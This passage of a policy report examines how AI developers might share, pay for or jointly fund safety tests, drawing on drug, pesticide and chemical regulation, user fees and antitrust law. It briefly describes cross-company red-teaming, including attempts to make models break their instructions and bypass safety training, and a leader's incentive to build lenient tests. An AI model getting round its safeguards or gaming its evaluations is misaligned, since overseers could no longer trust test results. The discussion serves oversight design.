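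Absolute recall rates can be fairly low. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that manufacturers had recalled 197 of 3,194 devices cleared through 510(k), or 6.2%. Only 11 of the recalls were in the most serious class. None of these studies shows how many recalls the FDA would have prevented by requiring trials of the same devices.

Most AI medical devices in the United States, such as software that helps radiologists read scans, also reach the market through 510(k). The recall studies cover devices in general and don't show whether comparison works for AI software. It may work less well for AI software than for a simple instrument. Two programs may detect the same share of tumours overall, but if their developers trained them on scans of different patients, one may miss more in older women or in images from a certain scanner.

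AI software also changes after it goes on sale. Since late 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a medical device together with a plan for future changes to it. The manufacturer specifies what it may change and how it will test each change, and can then make those changes without a new application. Developers of general AI models could use a similar plan for their own new versions. The plan would help a follower less, because the follower does not control how the leader's model changes.

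A medical program usually has one intended use, such as finding strokes on brain scans, while a general AI model has thousands of uses, including some its developer didn't foresee. This makes "the same intended use" a weak basis for comparing two chatbots, although it could work for the narrow systems Dodds had in mind, such as facial recognition.

### Which evidence can companies share?

Developers can share much of the work behind safety tests even if their models are too different for a regulator to rely on one model's results for the other. The Code has a category for "model-independent information", which can help developers assess several models. Its signatories also recognise the advantages of sharing test methods and infrastructure.

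Tests, test materials and threat studies are shareable if they are useful for more than one AI model. A test is model-specific if its results hold only for the model tested. One exercise can produce both shareable materials and model-specific results. For example, a company may share a simulated network with a competitor, but each must run its own model on it. A rule that made later developers pay for earlier work would therefore be better suited to the network than to the first developer's test score.

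| Evidence | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threat studies, such as an analysis of which steps in making a weapon are hardest | Shareable | They describe attackers and the outside world, so the findings apply whichever model an attacker uses |
| Test suites and simulated networks | Shareable | Testers can run the same tasks on any model, provided the answers stay out of its training data |
| Human baselines, such as experts' scores on a virology test | Shareable | They measure people, so testers can reuse them while the tasks and conditions stay the same |
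| Capability scores, including the results of uplift studies | Model-specific | They depend on the model's weights, tools and computing power, although a leader's high score can warn followers what to look for |
| Safeguard tests | Model-specific | They depend on the model's training and filters, and a new version can fail where the last one passed |
| Behaviour tests | Model-specific | Models with similar abilities can act differently, and ordinary prompts may not reveal rare behaviour |

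## What would a rule making AI followers pay look like?

The older laws suggest three ways to write a rule for shareable AI tests. Followers could use the leaders' tests for free after a fixed period, pay to use them immediately, or join the leaders in filing one common set of tests. Leigh Dodds's post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, comes closest to the third, but it gives no formula for dividing the cost, no time limit on payment and no penalty. Nobody seems to have worked out any of the three for AI, so the details below are inferences from the drug, pesticide and chemical rules, and the periods are only illustrative.

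### A gate before release

A rule making followers pay works only if a regulator can stop them from releasing untested models. Existing duties to test are too weak for that, and voluntary pledges are weaker still. The six companies that signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026 agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

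*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes requiring companies to share their safety test results and having independent bodies run tests too. Regulators could in time decide whether to authorise the release of high-risk models. If the results did not show that a model was acceptably safe, regulators could require more tests or stronger safeguards.

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) list what such a gate requires. The regulator must know which product and company it is regulating, be able to measure the risks, and be able to see whether the company has run its tests and whether anyone is developing products out of sight. Drugs meet these conditions fairly well. The product is a molecule, and health insurers help enforce the rules because they expect treatments to come from recognised providers and appear on official lists. Advanced AI meets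 the conditions badly because it is hard to say where one product ends and another begins, nobody knows all the ways a model might cause harm, and several companies may help develop and run it.

A narrower requirement would avoid some of these problems. The regulator could check only that a developer had run the required tests for each named risk and reported the results, much as ECHA checks that a chemical file is complete. It could also apply the requirement to a family of models instead of each release. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) suggests this approach for AI rules in general because separate requirements for every model may be redundant. A follower would then pay for a simulated network once and use it for all its models in that family.

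### Three designs

| | Exclusivity | Paid reliance | Joint filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | The first developer to submit a test that the regulator accepts | Anyone who submits such a test, including an outside tester | Every developer whose models need the test |
| What followers can use | Nothing without consent at first, then the test for free | The test, at once | The common tests, at once |
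| Who sets the price | The leader, during the exclusive period | The companies, or an arbitrator if they disagree | The group, with equal shares if it cannot agree |
| How long the right lasts | Six months | Three years | While the regulator still requires the test |
| What happens to a follower that refuses | It waits or builds its own test | It builds its own test, or the regulator stops its sales | It submits its own test, or the regulator stops its sales |

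Extending exclusivity beyond drugs has some academic support. Rai (2017), in *Risk Regulation and Innovation*, suggests considering it for data from diagnostic tests, after the US Supreme Court made those tests harder to patent. Rai thinks it could balance the interests of companies that produce data first and those that come later. Unlike Reichman, Rai does not object to exclusivity overlapping with patents, because the aim is to pool data, and regulators such as the FDA already collect it from everyone. Similarly, an AI developer might give a regulator more complete data if it were sure of a period of protection.

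However, exclusivity has a drawback for AI safety that it doesn't have for drugs. While a generic company waits, patients can take the original drug, which has been tested. An AI follower that doesn't want to wait may build a cheap substitute for the leader's test and use it to justify releasing its model. If the regulator rejects every substitute, the exclusivity period becomes a ban on competitors. If it accepts weak ones, followers can release models without running the best test, because exclusivity prevents them from using it.

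Paid reliance gives followers the test immediately. A follower would tell the regulator which tests it needed and promise to pay for them. A neutral body would then run them on the follower's model without revealing the questions. The companies could keep arguing about the price after the model went on sale, as pesticide makers can in the United States. Given the Monsanto ruling on promised confidentiality, Congress would be wise to announce the terms before developers submitted anything.

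The EU's chemical rules offer a way to deal with uncooperative leaders. *Data Citation and Compensation* (Burchi, Campbell and colleagues, 2011) describes the procedure for chemicals that were already on sale when REACH took effect. The owner of a study had one month to prove what it had cost. If the owner of an animal study refused, it could not complete its own registration until it cooperated, while the other companies could register without the study. A similar rule for AI might block a leader from releasing its next model until it documented its costs. That is a harsher penalty than losing the right to payment, but losing payment would hardly deter a leader that cares more about delaying rivals than about the money. AI followers should not be allowed to go ahead without the test, though, because the purpose of the rule is to get the test result. The neutral body should run the test even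 if the leader refuses to cooperate.

Under the same REACH procedure, a data owner could claim payment even if it didn't make or import the chemical. A similar rule for AI would let testing organisations such as SecureBio and SpecterOps collect fees from every developer that relied on their work. Outside testers would then depend less on the goodwill of any one company.

Joint filing would put all the developers that need a given test into one group. They would submit a common file of threat studies, test suites and human baselines, and each would add the results for its own models. If they couldn't agree on who should build a missing test, the regulator would decide. ECHA had this power under REACH, and said it would consider factors such as how actively each company had helped prepare the file.

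In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues for voluntary cooperation of this kind. Joint testing could reveal problems that a single developer would miss, and pooled computing power could help smaller developers. The main obstacle is American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead worries that the possibility of a lawsuit deters even legal cooperation, and proposes new legislation and clearer guidance from regulators. Anthropic asked the US government for such guidance in 2024. A legal duty to file jointly would remove much of this doubt, because the companies would be following the law rather than a private agreement. They would still need rules like REACH's ban on exchanging production and sales figures. An agreement to hold back new models until everyone had finished testing would be legally riskier, since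 it would limit what the companies sell.

### Why not ten or twelve years?

The ten years of exclusivity for American pesticides and the twelve years of payment under REACH suit products that sell for decades. If a leading AI developer replaces its best model every six months, ten years of exclusivity would span twenty models.

*AI in Pharmaceutical Research and Development* (2026) argues that even drug companies should get less exclusivity as AI makes their research faster and more likely to succeed, because exclusivity exists to compensate for cost, risk and delay. By that reasoning, a test for an AI model would justify months of exclusivity at most. But open-weight models trail the leaders by an estimated 3 to 12 months, so a period as short as two months would end before they arrived and achieve nothing. With six months, a follower three months behind would have to wait another three,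 while one nine months behind would not wait at all. The rule would delay only the closest competitors, which are probably the ones best able to pay.

The length of the right matters less if followers pay instead of waiting for it to expire. When the price depends on the test's cost, a longer period only means that more companies share the same bill. In practice, the right matters only while the test is useful. Test questions leak into training data, and simulated networks become too easy for newer models, but a threat study may stay relevant for years. Followers should therefore pay only for tests that the regulator still requires, and three years would cover most of the companies that arrive while a test is still useful.

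A leader might try to extend its right to payment by changing a few tasks every quarter and submitting the result as a new test. A rule modeled on pesticide law would encourage this, because that law gives each study its own payment period. The regulator could prevent this by letting the leader charge only for the cost of the changes.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose a leader spends $40 million on safety tests, with $24 million going to shareable tests and $16 million to tests that apply only to its own model. Followers share only the $24 million. The first follower pays the leader half, or $12 million. When a second follower joins, it pays $8 million, split equally between the leader and the first follower. Each of the three companies has then paid a net $8 million for the shareable tests.

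| Rule | Leader ($ million) | First follower | Second follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, one follower | 12 | 12 | – |
| Equal shares, two followers | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Shares by sales (70%, 20% and 10%) | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 |

If a follower's model-specific tests also cost $16 million, equal sharing reduces both its total bill and the leader's from $40 million to $24 million. Followers pay much less if costs are shared by sales. The leader then recovers only $7.2 million in total, compared with $16 million under equal shares, though it also has most of the market.

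Neither method charges followers for the time they save. Suppose that using the leader's tests lets each follower release its model three months sooner, and that the followers make profits of $10 million and $5 million a month. The three months are worth up to $30 million to the first and $15 million to the second. If an arbitrator charged each follower half of that value plus an equal $8 million share of the testing cost, they would pay $23 million and $15.5 million. The leader would collect $38.5 million for tests that cost it $24 million.

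An award like that would resemble the one in the Stauffer case, where the charge for early entry far exceeded the charge for the tests. Time is even more valuable in AI, because three months may be a third of a model's commercial life. But an AI follower can build its tests while it trains its model, so one that started a project like Zero Energy five months before its release date would lose no time. Arbitrators would have to guess how much of the delay a sensible follower would have avoided, and the two sides would offer very different estimates.

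Cost plus interest is a better basis. Bergeson & Campbell list it among the usual elements of pesticide data prices. If the leader in the example had paid for its tests a year before the first follower joined, 5% interest would raise the shared cost to $25.2 million and the follower's half to $12.6 million. That compensates the leader for its wait without letting it use safety tests to impose extra charges on competitors.

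### Would companies wait for others to test?

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) argues that AI developers have an incentive to free-ride on one another's data for training safer models, and the same applies to tests. If followers could use the leader's tests for free, a company in the example would save $24 million by waiting for another company to build them.

Equal sharing removes most of that saving, since every company eventually pays $8 million regardless of when it joins. The leader still has to pay $24 million at the start, and bears the whole cost if nobody follows. A company could avoid this risk only by delaying its own release, which could easily cost more.

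Going first can also mean waiting longer for approval. Stern (2014), in *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, examined American approvals of medical devices from 1977 to 2007 and compared the first company in each new product category with the next one to enter it. The pioneers spent 34% longer in the approval process, a difference of 7.2 months. For drugs, earlier studies had instead found that the first company had an advantage. The published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), roughly estimates that such a delay adds up to upwards of 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

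Stern found that the unfamiliarity of a technology explained little of the extra time regulators took. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives the example of implantable defibrillators, which the FDA first approved in 1983. From 1998, some modified versions got a new product code and met the same delay, although the agency had years of experience with such devices. They were delayed because nobody had settled what evidence a company in the new category should submit or how the FDA would judge it.

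Published guidance helped later companies a great deal. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that their approval times fell by 6.1 months, or about 40%, after the FDA issued guidance on nine types of device. Other changes over the same years may have contributed, but the defibrillator case suggests that experience alone did not produce the improvement. The guidance could come late, though. Companies began applying for approval of drug-coated stents in 2002, and the FDA had cleared four before publishing its criteria in 2008, according to MedWrench's *Two Eminent Reasons to Speed Device Approvals*.

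AI models are closer to devices than to drugs in this respect, because they vary widely and regulators have little experience with them. The first developer to face a new testing requirement might spend months working out with the regulator what would satisfy it. Its followers would benefit from the answer, but paying a share of the testing costs would not compensate the leader for the delay. It would be cheaper for the regulator to publish the criteria before anyone applies than to calculate compensation afterwards. Publishing them after the leader has been through the process would help only the followers.

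### Small developers

Stern also found that financially constrained companies were 25% to 52% less common among device pioneers than among the companies that followed them. If small AI developers also tend to be followers, a rule that makes followers pay will often make small companies pay large ones.

If a fourth developer with 1% of sales joined the three in the example, an equal share would cost it $6 million, which might be more than it earns from the model. A share based on sales would cost it $240,000. The regulator could reduce this further by charging developers only for tests of dangers their models could plausibly pose, as a small chemical importer pays only for the studies its tonnage requires.

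This is a good answer on the payment itself, but the main barrier is the cost of the small developer's own testing. If testing its model costs anything like $16 million, the developer will be kept out of the market however the other $24 million is divided. A strict testing duty would favour large companies with or without cost sharing. Regulators may be less concerned about this than they should be. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval systems work partly because a market has few enough companies for the regulator to watch.

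### Padded bills and easy tests

A leader that shares its costs has a reason to exaggerate them. If the leader in the example added $6 million of made-up expenses, the total would rise to $30 million and each of the three companies would owe $10 million. The leader would collect $20 million from the other two after spending only $24 million, so its own cost would fall from $8 million to $4 million. It could do this subtly, for example by billing the computing power for its tests at the price it charges customers instead of what it costs to supply.

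*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* addresses the reverse problem, in which a developer leaves activities out of its accounts to make a project look smaller. It recommends counting everything the developer spends on the way to the final system. The list of shared costs should be narrow. The leader could charge only for tests that the regulator had required and accepted, with an invoice or payroll record for each, and an auditor could check the computing costs. REACH's itemised bills show that this is feasible, although they did not end the disputes.

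Bad tests are a more serious problem than expensive ones. The leader wants its own model to pass, so it has a reason to build a test that misses the model's faults, and followers would then use the same flawed test. Joint filing doesn't solve this, because everyone in the group would like an easy test. The regulator therefore has to decide which tests are good enough. It could also let outside testers submit harder tests and collect payment for them, and make a leader return the fees for any test that turned out to be defective. The risk of having to repay $16 million would give the leader in the example some reason to look for flaws in its tests before its competitors did.

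### Foreign developers and free downloads

A foreign chemical manufacturer can appoint an "only representative" in the EU to take on its importers' duties. Burchi and colleagues note that ECHA considered it discriminatory to charge these representatives more than EU companies for the same study. An AI law could copy both rules. The law would cover foreign developers that want paying customers in the country, since the regulator could order those customers to stop using an unregistered model.

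Open-weight models are harder to cover. A developer that gives its model away has no sales, so it would owe nothing if costs were divided by sales. If costs were divided equally, a foreign developer might ignore the bill. The regulator could instead bill the companies that host the model or sell access to it. Large cloud providers might then refuse to carry unregistered models, a role somewhat like that of insurers for drugs. People who run the model on their own computers would still pay nothing.

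For open-weight models, testing matters more than payment. Anyone can download the model, so a neutral body can run the leader's tests on it without the developer's help. The results may come too late to stop the model from spreading, but the body can still warn companies that use it.

Developers that pay for a test may still have no right to use it in another country. British chemical companies had this problem with test data after the UK left the EU. An AI developer should insist from the start that its payment covers using the test with any regulator.

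### Secret and dangerous files

Companies have several motives for keeping safety work private, and payment addresses only some of them. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post from 2025, suggests that a developer may want a reputation as the only safe company, or a head start if the law becomes stricter. The post is speculative in places, and gives time pressure and the effort of publishing as likely explanations for most unpublished work. But it also cites interviews in which people in the self-driving car industry described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

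If being the only safe company is worth $100 million to the leader in the example, $16 million from its followers will not persuade it to share, so the law would have to require it. The post also mentions that secrecy could have a benefit, because companies that can't free-ride must employ their own safety teams, which may understand the methods better than teams that borrowed them. A sharing rule should therefore leave followers responsible for testing and fixing their own models.

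Some files, such as threat studies, contain dangerous information. Burchi and colleagues note that under REACH, the buyer of a letter of access typically gets a detailed summary but no copy of the full report. For AI, even the summary might have to leave out the most sensitive findings. The neutral body could tell each follower only its own model's scores and which kinds of request the model had failed to refuse. Price disputes would need similar care. An arbitrator has to decide what a test cost and whether it met a legal requirement, and can usually do so without reading the test questions.

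This secrecy makes it hard for the follower to check whether the test is any good, so it's more important for the regulator to employ people who can.

### Repaying leaders or making followers safer

A rule can repay the leader without making any follower safer, and the reverse is also possible.

| Rule | Does the leader get its money back? | Do followers become safer? |
|---|---|---|
| Followers pay a fee but need not run the tests | Yes | No |
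| Leaders must give every follower their tests for free | No | Yes, until the answers reach training data or leaders stop building tests |
| Followers must wait, or use weaker tests of their own | Partly, through higher sales | Probably not |
| Followers pay, run the tests and fix what they find | Yes | Yes |

The two aims conflict most over price. A high charge rewards the leader, but it also puts the follower further behind, and the follower may save money by cutting tests of its own safeguards, which nobody else can run for it in advance. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They were playing a simplified game, not running companies, so the result is only suggestive. It fits the observation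 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals.

Making followers wait is risky for the same reason. Making followers safer calls for a low charge and a strict duty to run the tests, while keeping leaders investing in new tests requires a charge that covers at least most of what followers would otherwise have had to contribute. Cost-based payment comes reasonably close to serving both goals, which is its main advantage over a royalty or a waiting period.

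A rule making followers pay would do little to slow AI development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that compete to reach highly advanced AI first while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. The baseline assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if they race. Requiring every developer to use a quarter of its computing power for safety lowers this to 53.6%, but a common limit on research into more capable models lowers it to 4.1%. The safety requirement helps less because each developer still has as much to gain from arriving early. The percentages follow from illustrative assumptions and are not forecasts.

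Sharing tests could even add to the pressure. A follower that saves three months can release its model three months sooner, and a leader that expects this may hurry too. The regulator could prevent some of this by requiring followers to use part of the time they save to test their own safeguards for longer. In the example, a follower that used one of its three months this way would still release its model two months sooner, and its testers would have a month with the model instead of a few days.

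## Would shared or public funding of AI safety tests work better?

Taxpayers or the whole industry could fund the safety tests that several developers need, and let everyone use them. Followers would then owe the leaders nothing, because no single company would have paid for the tests. Reichman prefers this approach for clinical trials, despite also suggesting a royalty that generic drug companies would pay.

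### Clinical trials as a public good

Lewis, Reichman and So (2007) argue in *The Case for Public Funding and Public Oversight of Clinical Trials* that clinical trials are public goods and that the public should pay for them. Their main concern is that a company testing its own drug wants it to pass. Morten and Kapczynski (2021) cite an estimate in *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted* that industry funds about 90% of trials of experimental drugs and devices. Reichman cites a study of trials comparing antipsychotic drugs, in which 90% of company-sponsored trials favoured the sponsor. According to the study's title, olanzapine beat risperidone, risperidone beat quetiapine, and quetiapine beat olanzapine, which can't all be right if the trials measured the same thing.

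Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx, which had earned it $2 billion a year, because the drug caused heart attacks and strokes. Researchers later found warning signs in data that the FDA had held for almost three and a half years before the withdrawal. Morten and Kapczynski conclude that the FDA should publish such data. Reichman agrees but thinks publication is not enough, because companies can avoid trials that might produce bad news. Of 23 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved on a fast track, only six had the completed follow-up trials needed for regular approval.

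Under the proposal, the government would award testing contracts to organisations with no ties to drug companies, much as it awards research grants. Scientific reviewers would check the design of each trial for bias, and the government would publish the results. It would pay most of the cost, and a larger share for drugs that promised the greatest benefit. Companies would pay the rest, which would discourage them from submitting weak candidates at public expense. The government could also hold back most of its money for the early trials until the final trial succeeded. A company that won little funding could still run its own trials.

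Reichman expects the total cost of testing to fall, because testers would repeat less work and companies would learn from one another's failures. The government could recover its spending through lower prices for the drugs it buys. Lewis and colleagues also suggest a tax on drug companies as a source of funds. They would introduce the system gradually: the government would first take over the management of trials, then run pilot projects on the most promising drugs, and evaluate the pilots before expanding.

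The argument about biased tests also applies to AI developers, but the method of recovering the cost probably doesn't. Governments buy far less AI than medicine, and safety tests probably make up a smaller share of an AI model's price than trials do of a drug's. A public programme for AI would need money from taxpayers or developers.

### Bureaucracy, delay and the choice of tests

DiMasi (2007) opposes replacing patents with direct government funding and control of drug development, and proposes reducing what insured patients pay for their medicine instead. His objection applies less to Reichman's plan, which keeps patents and lets companies choose which drugs to develop.

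Rodwin's *Independent Clinical Trials to Test Drugs* describes how American officials weighed similar objections decades earlier. In 1977 a government panel considered having the government run all drug trials. The panel worried that this would require a large bureaucracy, which would have to judge its own work. The FDA feared that a government with a monopoly on testing would decide which drugs companies developed. The panel preferred to have the government hire independent researchers and charge the drug's maker for their work. Congress never required this, so there is little experience to judge it by.

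Under the panel's plan, the company would still pay for the tests but would no longer choose the tester. Rodwin considers that choice the root of the problem. Drug companies already use outside researchers for most trials, but those researchers report to the company and depend on it for their next contract. Outside testers of AI models are in much the same position.

Rodwin doubts that independent testing would delay new drugs much. Human trials already take six to nine years, so a month spent choosing a tester would add little more than 1%. But a month is longer than either AISI or SecureBio spent testing GPT-6.2 Astra, so a public testing body for AI would have to build its tests and hire its testers before a developer asked for testing.

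Even a tester that the government selects may be lenient with a company that gives it other work. Rodwin considers banning such work, but expects a ban would leave too few qualified testers. The alternative is to offer contracts only to organisations that earn no more than 40% of their revenue from drug companies, and to prefer those that earn no more than 10%. A cap would also suit AI better than a ban, since AI has few independent testers.

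The FDA's concern about research priorities is less serious for AI, because a body that tests finished models does not choose which models companies build. But it would choose which dangers to test for, and developers might prepare for those tests and neglect other risks. Developers and charities should therefore remain free to pay for additional tests, as drug companies could under Reichman's plan.

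### What governments and companies already share

Britain comes closest to public funding of AI tests. DSIT, the science and technology ministry, plans to cut AISI's annual budget from £66 million to £60 million and hold it there until 2029/30. If AISI spent all £60 million on simulated networks, it could buy about 100 a year at the price it agreed to pay Hack the Box. A fairly small public budget could therefore cover many of the tests that followers need.

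Followers can read AISI's published findings for free, and AISI can test their models too. But British taxpayers are paying to test American companies' models. Reichman foresaw this problem with drug trials and wanted governments to divide the cost according to their ability to pay. Otherwise countries would free-ride on one another as companies do now.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the American counterpart of AISI. In May 2026 it agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on revised terms. Including xAI is useful because it had been less open than the leaders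 about who tested its models. A follower without an agreement gets only what CAISI publishes.

Companies also share some information privately. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Its members agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Members and philanthropists also set up a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. Followers outside the group can read what the researchers publish, but have no right to the information members exchange.

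Companies have also contributed to a government programme. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control. That pledge and others brought the project's total funding to more than £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The companies contributed voluntarily, and their money pays for research rather than a common set of safety tests.

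### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released. Each company presumably paid for the tests it ran. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some of their models' safeguards to keep those safeguards from interfering with the tests.

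The Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but they resisted attempts to bypass their safety training less well than two of OpenAI's models. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions designed to catch invented facts, while OpenAI's models refused less often and made more mistakes. Anthropic's tests covered subjects that OpenAI had not prioritized, such as whistleblowing.

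OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run on a competitor's models, which is an encouraging sign for shared testing, but the results were harder to compare. In one test, OpenAI took conversations that people had found by trying to make particular models break their instructions, and replayed them to other models. A model could pass because nobody had looked for its weaknesses. In another test, the Claude models performed about as well as OpenAI's o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

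Anthropic said it hoped the exercise would help "establish production-ready best practices," according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Other developers could read the results and some of the prompts for free, but they would have needed the full sets of prompts and the grading software to run the same tests on their own models.

### A levy on developers

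A levy would charge every developer a regular fee to fund a common testing programme. The closest model is the user fees that Congress created in 1992 to help pay for the FDA's drug reviews. The table gives the main rates for fiscal year 2027, from the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* and from *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* by RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists.

| Fee | Amount |
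|---|---|
| Application for a new drug, with clinical data | $4,600,753 |
| Application for a new drug, without clinical data | $2,300,376 |
| Annual fee for an approved prescription drug | $416,857 |
| Application for a generic drug | $375,684 |
| Annual fee for a large generic company | $1,927,291 |
| Annual fee for a medium-sized generic company | $770,916 |
| Annual fee for a small generic company | $192,729 |

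These fees pay for the FDA's work, and drug companies still pay for their own trials. An AI levy would use the same method to pay for the tests themselves.

The FDA starts with the revenue it needs, which for prescription drugs in 2027 is about $1.5 billion before adjustments. It raises 20% of this from application fees and 80% from annual fees, under the rule in its *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026*. It then sets each fee by dividing that share of the revenue by the number of payments it expects, so nobody has to calculate what it cost to review a particular drug.

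Suppose an AI testing body needs $80 million a year, roughly AISI's budget. It raises 20% of this by charging $1.6 million for each of the ten new models it expects. The other $64 million comes from annual fees. Medium-sized developers pay 40% of the large developers' rate and small developers pay 10%, the same percentages that apply to generic drug companies.

| Size of developer | Number | Annual fee for each ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
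|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| Medium | 5 | 3.2 | 16 |
| Small | 10 | 0.8 | 8 |

A small developer that released one model would pay $2.4 million that year. The FDA can waive a small company's fee for its first application, and a similar waiver would cut the developer's bill to $0.8 million. The other developers would have to make up the difference.

The levy avoids most of the disputes seen in the pesticide and chemical systems. A follower can use the common tests as soon as it needs them, and no arbitrator has to decide what they were worth. Leaders don't have to pay for tests years before anyone shares the cost. They also can't pass on inflated bills to competitors, because the testing body buys the tests itself and can invite several suppliers to bid.

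The disputes would then be about how large the budget should be and how to spend it. Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years, and the current law runs until September 2027. A similar deadline for AI would give developers a regular chance to push for a smaller budget or easier tests. If the body earned most of its money from fees on new models, it would also lose revenue whenever it discouraged a release. Relying mainly on annual fees, as the FDA does, reduces that pressure.

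Foreign developers and developers of free models would be as hard to charge as under a rule requiring payments between rivals. However, the body could classify developers by the computing power they use instead of their sales.

### When rivals pool their tests

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that American courts treat price fixing between competitors as illegal without considering its possible benefits. They judge most other agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, an approach called the rule of reason.

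An agreement to build a test together would probably fall under the rule of reason. Leaders would take a much greater antitrust risk if they jointly set the price followers must pay for the leaders' tests, as would developers if they agreed how much of their testing costs to pass on to customers. A levy reduces this risk because the law sets the fee and each company decides for itself what to charge its customers.

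Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may also explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models. This made the tests less useful, since a developer can fix a fault more safely before release.

One remedy is to build on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research. It also limits damages to the actual loss, whereas antitrust law normally triples them. Felstead thinks that carefully written safety projects could already qualify. But the act excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would not protect developers that agreed to stop work on a model after a test revealed a danger. Felstead wants Congress to allow such pauses if they are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific risk.

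Congress could also copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats for security purposes. Without new legislation, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan before they start.

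Shared testing doesn't require companies to agree on prices or delay their products, so new guidelines would probably be enough. The guidelines should favour pools that admit any developer on the same terms. Otherwise, leading developers could design a test together, persuade a regulator to require it, and keep other developers from using it.

### Which tests to fund in common

Shared or public funding best suits the parts of safety testing that can be shared. It should not cover everything a developer does to make its own model safe.

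| Work | Who should pay | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Building threat studies, test suites and human baselines | All developers, through a levy, with some public money | Independent organisations under contract |
| Running required tests on a finished model | The model's developer, at cost | A tester that the public body chooses |
| Testing a model during development and fixing its safeguards | The developer | The developer |
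| Looking for new kinds of danger | Public funds, charities and individual developers | Any qualified group |

Developers should pay for test runs on their own models for the same reason that Reichman wants drug companies to contribute to their trials. If testing were free, a developer could submit every minor version and fill the public body's schedule. The charge could still be low for tests that are cheap to run once built.

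Developers have to run safeguard tests themselves during development, because an outside body could not follow every change to every company's model. That body should still repeat the most important tests on the version the developer plans to release.

For behaviour tests, a common fund can pay for the scenarios and the grading software, but testers also have to search for each model's own weaknesses, as the replayed conversations in OpenAI's tests showed.

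Common funding looks better than payments between rivals for tests that a regulator can specify in advance. Later developers pay less when they need the test, and someone with no model to sell chooses the tester. The one advantage of payments between rivals is that they reward a company for inventing a useful test that no public body thought to order. A common fund could offer a similar reward by buying such tests from whoever built them, including the leading developers. It would have to agree on a price only once for each test.
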